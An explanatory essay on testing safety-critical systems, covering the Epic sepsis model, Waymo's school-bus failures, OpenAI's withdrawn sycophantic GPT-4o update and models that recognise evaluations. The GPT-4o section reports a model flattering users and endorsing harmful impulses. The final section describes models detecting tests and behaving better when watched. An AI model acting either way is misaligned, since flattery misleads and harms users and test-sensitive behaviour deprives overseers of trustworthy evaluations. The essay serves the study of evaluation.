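Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version of the model in two ways on the same 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. When they gave each stay one result, the AUC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, the AUC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

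In the first method, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for each patient with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for every other patient. In the second, they took the highest score from the previous two hours at each hour of a stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

An invented example shows how the results can differ. The model scores three patients at 6, 12 and 18 hours after admission, and the alert threshold is a score of 25. Only patient A develops sepsis, at hour 22.

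| Patient | Hour 6 | Hour 12 | Hour 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Evaluating the model by stay gives an AUC of 1 and a positive predictive value of 100%, because A's score in the eight hours before onset is 30, B and C never exceed 20, and the only patient flagged has sepsis. Both figures are lower when each score is evaluated separately. Only A's 30 comes within eight hours of sepsis, and it is higher than seven of the other eight scores but lower than A's own 40, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.88. One of the two alerts counts as false, so the positive predictive value is 50%.

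If the hospital mutes alerts for eight hours after each one so that staff get fewer of them, the alert at hour 12 silences the one at hour 18, leaving the model with no correct alerts. Something like this seems to have happened at Tufts, where simulated muting lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53.

The alert at hour 12 came ten hours before patient A's sepsis, so whether it was false depends on how staff use alerts. It might have been useful to a nurse who put the patient on a watch list, but perhaps not to a doctor who had to decide at once whether to give antibiotics. Evaluating the model by hospital stay is reasonable if staff use the first alert to start closer monitoring. If they must respond to every alert, the results for individual scores describe their workload better.

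The unit of analysis alone does not explain the low AUC at Tufts. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual scores, looking 12 hours ahead, and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 using the Sepsis-3 definition and looking eight hours ahead. Both studies used versions of the model retrained on local records, while Tufts used the general version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so giving higher scores at times when sepsis is more common did not raise the model's AUC.

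The rarity of sepsis also keeps the positive predictive value low. At Tufts, where 3.3% of stays involved sepsis, about one in seven flagged patients had it. If the share were 18%, as in the Colorado study, and the sensitivity and false-positive rate stayed the same, more than half of flagged patients would have sepsis, but the AUC would still be 0.86.

The model's performance at Tufts also differed by age, which the averages don't show. Among patients over 69, the AUC was 0.75, and the model flagged 32% of those without sepsis, compared with 12% across all ages. Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of the stays but about 60% of the patients wrongly flagged.

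### Testing a model before switching it on

Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. A hospital can start this testing, called *local validation*, by using old records to calculate the scores that past patients would have received and comparing those scores with the patients' outcomes. This is fairly quick, but old records may contain entries that staff made hours after the event, which a live model would not have had in time.

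In a *silent trial*, the model runs on current patients, using their records as they are at that moment. The software stores the model's scores without showing them to staff, so they can't influence treatment. The hospital can count how many alerts each ward would have received and try different thresholds.

Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, before any nurse had to answer an alert. They matched each of the model's inputs to the hospitals' own records, retrained the model on about 250,000 past visits, and stored its scores for five and a half months. They also reviewed 35 patient records by hand to check that their software identified sepsis correctly. At a threshold of 9, which balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model found 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, typically 3.4 hours before onset. But it flagged 21% of all visits, and only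 11% of those involved sepsis.

Smaller hospitals need longer to collect enough cases to measure the model's sensitivity. Measuring a sensitivity of around 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 cases of sepsis (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05²), or about 11,200 stays if 3.3% of stays involve sepsis. The Tufts hospitals, which count emergency visits as stays, would need about four weeks to reach that number, while a hospital with 50 stays a day would need more than seven months. If the model works, some patients during that time will not get a warning that could have helped them.

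The hospital also needs to decide what to measure. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) analysed 85,160 stays at NewYork-Presbyterian, which was considering Epic's score as a trigger for alerts, and showed that a model with a higher AUC can serve patients worse when staff have limited time. For example, a team might have time to visit only the top-ranked of ten patients, two of whom have sepsis. If a model ranks those two second and third, its AUC is 0.88, but the team visits a patient without sepsis. The team would visit a patient with sepsis if it used a model that ranked the two first and seventh, although that model's AUC is only 0.69.

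A silent trial is easiest before a hospital depends on the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the four health systems already relied on the model for patient care and could not turn the alerts off.

Even a good result in a silent trial doesn't show that alerts help patients, because nobody acts on the alerts. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study that suggested better outcomes with Epic's model. It found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff looking harder for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one. A stronger test would show the alerts for a randomly chosen half of patients, hide them for the rest, and compare how many in each group survive.

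## Driverless cars and stopped school buses

A large hospital can collect a few hundred cases of sepsis in weeks and count how many a model misses. A driverless car's worst failures are much rarer, so its developer may drive millions of miles without seeing one. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 100 million miles when its cars began repeatedly passing school buses that had stopped for children.

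A stopped US school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on a hinged arm. Other drivers have to wait, because children may be crossing the road. Failing to stop for a bus that is loading or unloading is illegal in all 50 states, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*.

### A fault that arrived with an update

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains the cause. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 it issued a software version with a new method for predicting what other road users would do, and most cars received it in mid-September. When a car stopped for a school bus, the new version sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus. The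 car then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. That day, one of its cars in Atlanta stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm, near children who were getting off. A media report of the incident led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, given how far the cars had driven.

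That month Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in such passes and found the cause. They changed the software so that waiting for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way, and Waymo installed the change on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the fault and no collisions.

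### Passes after the fix

Most of the reported passes come from Texas, where the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras recorded 19 passes by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

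In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers complained that five of the passes came after Waymo had assured them on 5 November that updates were in place. A student was still in the road during one of those five. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when buses carry students, and Waymo refused.

Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so those five passes don't prove that it failed. The later ones are harder to explain. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests with two cars, but two or three more passes followed. The count reached 25 by 10 February, according to School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving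 a Waymo vehicle* reported one more on 25 March.

By these figures, the rate in Austin fell from 1.5 passes a week before mid-November to about 0.5 a week from then until 10 February, a period that included the winter holidays. So the fix probably prevented many passes, but not all.

At least one later pass had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. The question was whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.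 Five human drivers also passed the bus.

The November fix would not have prevented this pass, because the car stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it wrong information. Testing the driving software alone would also have missed the problem, so Waymo would have had to test it together with the human assistants.

### Where the inquiries stand

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a *recall query*, which examines whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

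NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it counted came after the software fix seems to conflict with Austin's figures, in which 19 of about 26 passes came before the fix. NHTSA must have counted a different set of incidents, but its total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Even if most incidents came after the fix, their rate may still have fallen, because the faulty version was in wide use for only about two months and Waymo's weekly driving roughly doubled between October 2025 and March 2026.

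Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March. In cities where few buses carry cameras, that is weak evidence that its cars now stop for them. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to see a car pass a stopped bus. He expected the NTSB to publish its final report 12 to 24 months after it began investigating in January 2026. The investigation was still open in November.

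### How many miles would prove a car safe

Could Waymo have shown that its cars were safe by driving them far enough before release? Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, calculated the distance required in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−*rm*). As with the rule of three, the developer asks how far the cars must go before a clean record would be a surprise at the human rate:

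e^(−*rm*) = 0.05

*m* = −ln 0.05 / *r* = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

After 275 million miles without a death, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate takes even more miles than putting an upper bound on it. To estimate a rate near the human one to within 20%, the developer would need to observe about 96 deaths (1.96² / 0.2²), which would take 8.8 billion miles at that rate.

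A large commercial fleet covers these distances much faster. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, enough to reach 275 million in about 16 months. But the cars drive those miles among the public, so the evidence is available only after release.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

Less severe crashes are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. If human drivers had a crash with a serious injury every 5 million miles, for example, 15 million miles without one would be enough to show that a driverless car was no worse.

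In June 2026, Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas, using data covering more than 220 million miles. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury, whoever was at fault. This is strong evidence that the cars have been much safer overall. Unlike tests, crash records also include harm from causes that nobody thought to test, in proportion to how often those causes lead to crashes.

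They could not have exposed the school bus failure, though, because none of the reported passes led to a collision. Twenty-five passes without a collision also don't show that passing a bus is safe, since by the rule of three they are compatible with a collision in as many as 12% of passes. When asked about the buses, Waymo said that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. That comparison helps a city decide whether to allow the cars at all, but it doesn't measure whether they stop for school buses.

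A more direct measure would compare the shares of stopped buses that Waymo's cars and human drivers pass illegally. School Transportation News published a rough comparison by vehicle. About 8,000 of Austin's 2.1 million vehicles had passed a bus illegally since mid-August, or one in 263. Waymo had 25 illegal passes with just over 100 cars, or about one for every four cars. That makes Waymo's rate about 65 times as high, but the ratio is inflated because a taxi that drives all day meets many more buses than a private car does. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo did perhaps ten times worse than human drivers, while Waymo maintains that it does better. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

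The crash record also matters to the dispute over whether Waymo should have paused its service. If passengers had switched to cars with human drivers during a pause, more people might have been hurt in crashes. But the district had asked Waymo to pause only at certain hours. Koopman adds that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used school bus tracking apps to avoid the buses.

### Why every software change reopens the question

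Strictly speaking, miles are evidence only about the software version that drove them. Waymo's August version was in wide use for roughly eight weeks, when the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week. That is about 16 million miles, or 6% of RAND's figure of 275 million. A company that replaces its software every few months may never reach that figure with one version.

Developers can reasonably argue that earlier miles still count for something after an update, since most of the software stays the same. A new menu on the passenger's screen, for example, would not invalidate a driving record. But it can be hard to tell which changes are harmless. Waymo had changed how the software made predictions, not how it handled school buses, and the features that keep cars from blocking other vehicles had caused no such failure before.

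Koopman pointed out that if the failure was old, Waymo had either not known about it or not dealt with it, and if it was new, the earlier miles had not predicted how the current software would behave. According to Waymo's recall report, this particular fault appeared only with the August version. But the engineers were investigating "increased rates" of passes, which suggests that some happened before that version. Any earlier passes must have had another cause.

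Developers can rerun earlier tests on each new version to check that it still does what the old one did. This is called *regression testing*, and it detects a new failure only if one of the tests covers it.

### Sorting scenarios by what is known

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, offers a way to decide what to test. It covers dangers that arise even when no part of the vehicle has broken. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor. In the school bus failure, nothing had broken. The software applied its rule about blocking other vehicles when it was dangerous to move.

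The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous. The table applies this to Waymo's case. The first three examples are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car waits at a stopped school bus. | Low sun hides the stop arm from the cameras, and the developers know it. |
| **Unknown** | The car meets an ice-cream van with flashing lights, which nobody has tested, and handles it well. | The car calculates that it is blocking the school bus and drives on. |

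Developers deal with known hazards by changing the design or restricting where and when the car may drive, then testing whether the change worked. To find unknown hazards, they look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that lead to dangerous behaviour. They analyse the design, drive on many kinds of road and vary simulated traffic at random. Each hazard they find becomes a known one they can work on, and they keep looking after release. They aim to make both hazardous groups small, especially the unknown one. The standard requires developers to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable but doesn't set a number.

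Developers can estimate how often new kinds of event will occur, even though they can't count unknown hazards directly. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If test drivers have recorded 400 unusual events, and 12 kinds occurred only once, then about 3% of further unusual events should be of a new kind. The estimate doesn't show how dangerous the new kinds will be, and it applies only while the roads stay the same.

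A software update can also make the sorting out of date. Before an update in August 2025, Waymo's engineers could have listed a stopped school bus as known and not hazardous. The update made it hazardous in some circumstances, and the engineers learned this only from events on the road.

### Scenario libraries and simulation

Developers keep the situations they want to test in a *scenario library*. Each entry describes a road layout, the other road users and what the car must do to pass the test. They draw on traffic law, crash reports and recordings from their own cars, then vary the details. For a stopped school bus, they might use four directions of approach, three road widths, five distances between the car and the bus when the lights come on, and three positions of the bus, each with or without children crossing and with or without traffic behind the car. That makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 2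 × 2 = 720 versions. A simulator can run all of them for every software update without putting a child at risk.

Testers can find a rare failure much faster by choosing the conditions deliberately than by waiting for it to occur. In January 2026, Waymo said its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week (Carrier Management, 2026). Suppose they met 3,000 stopped buses a week and passed two illegally. Testers would need about 4,500 typical encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one illegal pass, and 200 attempts in a parking lot would give them only about a one in eight chance. But if the failure always occurs when the bus is at a certain angle to the car, one test at that angle would reveal it.

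Developers can also replay recordings of real drives to see what a new version of the software would have done. This works until the new version acts differently from the car that made the recording. If the recorded car waited for a stopped school bus and the new version drives on, the recording can't show how the children would have reacted, so the simulator has to generate their movements.

Critics object that a simulator contains only what its builders thought of. If simulated buses always stand squarely in their lane, no number of runs will reveal a failure that depends on the bus's angle. Recordings and random variation partly address this, because both can produce combinations that nobody listed. But the builders still decide which details can vary, how simulated people move, and what counts as a failure. If they count only collisions, a car that drives past a stopped school bus without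 hitting anyone will pass the test.

### What Waymo could have found before release

The situation was foreseeable, because American drivers know the law on school buses and Waymo's own design included school buses among the vehicles its cars should not block. It was harder to foresee that a new prediction method would make a waiting car behave as if it were in the way.

The public record does not show whether Waymo tested the August version on stopped school buses. Waymo may have left them out, tested them only in conditions that did not trigger the fault, or seen cars drive on without counting this as an error. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, asked for every relevant test and simulation, and for the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The recall report says only that Waymo installed the November fix after "successful validation",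 and does not describe the tests.

The fault may have been harder to find on the road because the release was on 20 August. Most schools were on holiday in the weeks before, so test cars would have encountered few school buses. Waymo's cars had presumably recorded many stopped buses in the spring, and replaying those recordings with the new software might have shown cars starting to move too early. That depends on how often the fault occurred and how accurately the replay reproduced the new predictions.

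Koopman argues that developers should make a special effort to test how cars handle school buses early in design, because machine learning is likely to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules. Waymo has since had trouble with other such situations. In June 2026 it recalled software that could let its cars drive into closed construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, 2026). *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports two more recalls that November, days after the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned places where people direct traffic by hand.

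## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. None of OpenAI's release tests measured this fault, though some of its testers had felt before the release that something was off.

Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*. A sycophantic model gives people the answers they want to hear, even if those answers are false or bad for them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures three forms of it: giving up a correct answer when the user objects, echoing the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image too much (*social sycophancy*). A tester can check the first form against an answer key, but no such key exists for social sycophancy, which the April complaints were mostly about.

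### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its detailed account of the episode. Users complained almost at once. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, recount. Another user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and Fortune reported that the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". A third pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

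By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see from user feedback and internal data that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its *system prompt*, the instructions that ChatGPT's software adds to every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got it first and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

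OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the late March version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. The April version was in use for only a few days, so it can't account for a pattern that lasted months.

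### What the checks measured

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran an *A/B test*, in which some users get a new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. The version called HH did best and became the April update. The table combines accounts from OpenAI and from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

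| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert trials, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model's behaviour seemed right to experienced staff who talked to it | Some testers said it felt off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether malicious users could get harmful help, but also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
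| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, choices between two answers, and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

The safety evaluations mostly covered deliberate misuse, whereas sycophancy harms users with no bad intent. OpenAI also measured some other misbehaviour, such as deception, but mainly to track progress, not to decide whether to release a model.

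None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this research part of the release process. The lack of a sycophancy test is surprising, because OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. In Google's study of models with equal scores, someone had to name a required behaviour before anyone could test it, and OpenAI had already done that for sycophancy.

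Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If so, the testers had identified a problem specific enough for OpenAI to measure.

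### Why users' approval was misleading

People often like sycophantic answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study by Anthropic in which models trained to predict human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a later experiment with 2,405 people that Stanford researchers published in *Science*. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

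A larger A/B test would not have solved this problem. Suppose two versions of a model do equally well in 90% of conversations, such as those about recipes or code. In the other 10%, people ask about their own plans and feelings, and prefer the more flattering version 65% of the time. Its overall share of wins is

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 65% = 51.5%

With 100,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points, so chance can't explain the flattering version's lead. More comparisons would make the company more certain that users prefer this version, but wouldn't show whether its advice is good.

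Many people complained after the release even though the A/B test result was positive. An A/B test reports averages, so its result can be positive even if a minority strongly dislikes the new version. People's reactions to single answers may also differ from the opinions they form over several days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

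### How the training may have caused it

OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each one shapes the model's behaviour.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of fresh data and the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

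An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals that reflect users' approval score them 0.4 and 0.9. Two proposed changes each move 20% of the total weight from the main signal to the approval signals.

| Weights (main signal, approval) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before either change (100%, 0%) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
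| Either change alone (80%, 20%) | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Both changes (60%, 40%) | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Training favours the flattering answer over the frank one only when both changes are made. Testing each change separately would not reveal this, so the developer has to test the combined model for sycophancy. OpenAI evaluated the combined model but did not test it for sycophancy.

Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations users liked. The company had relied on users' preferences before, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The report describes how ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day to choose between two answers. Early versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science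 and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare models. Engineers kept using such choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to the sycophancy. The company said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

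### Should the testers' doubts have blocked the release?

The update had good scores, but some testers felt uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had reacted well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. A commentary reposted in ISPR's *Perils of presence* asked why a company would employ expert testers if it gave their judgement no more weight than that of ordinary users.

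The best reason to listen to testers is that they can notice problems nobody has thought to measure. Good scores on maths or coding aren't evidence against a complaint about flattery, because those tests measure something else. The A/B result isn't evidence against it either, because flattery can raise users' approval.

But testers also object to harmless changes, so blocking every update they dislike would delay many sound ones. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would object to 4 faulty updates and 19 sound ones, so only 17% of their objections would be correct. Blocking all 23 would still be worthwhile if releasing a faulty update did more than about five times as much harm as delaying a sound one. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a fault that affects advice on health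 or relationships seems likely to meet that condition, provided the delay is short.

Testers' tastes can also differ from users' needs, so a small team with a permanent veto could impose its own idea of a good personality on all users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

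OpenAI could have paused the release briefly to measure what made the testers uneasy. It might have written 200 messages in which someone describes a bad plan, then counted how often the old and new versions endorsed the plan. If the rates were 20% and 35%, the difference would be more than three times its standard error. Such a test takes days, and OpenAI had made only five major updates of this kind in about a year. Once someone has defined the problem, other people or models can do the scoring. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a questionnaire that its developers validated with human raters. Three language models using the questionnaire also reliably distinguished chatbots set up to be highly sycophantic from those set up not to be.

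### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give expert trials more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Most importantly, it promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.

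Within months, OpenAI published results from the sycophancy test in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety testing. The test scores models' answers in fixed conversations that could provoke sycophancy, and lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early tests with real users, the standard model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

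OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. If training and testing rely on similar judgements, a model can learn to avoid the flattery that the scorer detects and still flatter people in other ways. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the short-term improvement but warns that training against visible sycophancy could eventually make sycophancy subtler and more dangerous.

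OpenAI also began testing for emotional reliance, using a new set of test conversations that it announced in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* in October 2025. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). This resembles the promised early trial, although partners may not be typical users. OpenAI has also started replaying real conversations with new models before release. The August 2026 card for ChatGPT's new default models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has sections on mental health and emotional reliance but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results.

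Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI now lets behavioural problems block a release, because they rarely hear about models it holds back. In August 2026, it released GPT-5.6 Sol despite conflicting test results. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of the model's answers broke OpenAI's rules, up from 3.3% for the previous default model. OpenAI released it because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad answers, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Unlike the A/B test of April 2025, these trials measured harmful answers and not just approval. But harmful answers are much rarer in ordinary use than in tests designed to provoke them, so a small trial could miss an increase.

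OpenAI still faces commercial pressure to please users. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that, in a December 2025 memo, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from having too much influence.

### Later tests of sycophancy

Independent tests still find sycophancy in models from many companies. In the *Science* study that Lee describes, people endorsed users' actions 39% of the time, and 11 models endorsed them 49 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also tested the models on about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum. Most commenters on each post had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

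*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a test of 102 models, including GPT-5.6, from 17 companies. Every model gave more reasons for what the user was considering than against it. That alone doesn't prove a fault, because some plans deserve support. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and newer models did not tend to be more sycophantic.

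How much sycophancy a developer finds depends heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found none in 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompting method and test when it used simple tests, such as whether a model retracts a correct answer under pressure. But on a test of social sycophancy, one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the user's slanted framing of a conflict in 50% of cases with ordinary step-by-step prompting. That test had only 10 prompts, so the 50% is very uncertain, but a developer who ran only the simple tests would have had no reason to look further.

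An average can also hide high rates of sycophancy on particular topics. Willison quotes Anthropic's 2026 analysis of conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Test results may also depend on how testers reach a model. Researchers usually send prompts through a developer interface, while most people use an app, which can add its own system prompt. A company that wants to know how its chatbot treats users therefore needs to test the app as well as the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two routes for four chatbots, using the same 1,000 prompts for several of its measures.

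## Language models that recognise tests

OpenAI missed sycophancy in April 2025 because none of its release tests measured it. Even when a developer tests for the right fault, the result can be misleading if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it identifies its situation as a test, correctly or not. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

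Suppose a model behaves badly in 2% of the conversations it takes for real and in none of those it takes for tests. It recognises 99% of tests, and it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. Its failure rates are then

in tests: 0.01 × 2% = 0.02%

in use: 0.95 × 2% = 1.9%

A team that ran 3,000 test conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, although the true rate in use is 19 times as high. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model would recognise those too.

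A test can also overstate the failure rate, because a model that judges its situation to be simulated may do things it would not do if it judged the situation to be real.

### Detecting a test, saying so, and acting on it

Recognising a test spoils the result only if it changes the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a maths exam and solves the problems as usual still gets an accurate score. Researchers therefore try to measure separately whether a model can detect a test, whether it says that it is in one, and whether it acts differently as a result.

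Researchers measure how well a model detects tests by showing it the record of a conversation and asking whether it came from a test or from real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues published the first systematic study of this kind in 2025. Their study tested nine leading models on 1,000 records from 61 sources. The highest AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work.

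Li and colleagues tested 12 models on a newer collection and measured AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones. The two studies used different records, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 is weak evidence of how fast the ability is growing.

The scores also depend on how researchers ask their questions. Needham and colleagues chose theirs to suit one model, GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions can understate another model's AUC by up to 0.08. The writing style of the model in the record also affects the scores. Every model that judged the records found those written by one Claude model the most like real use.

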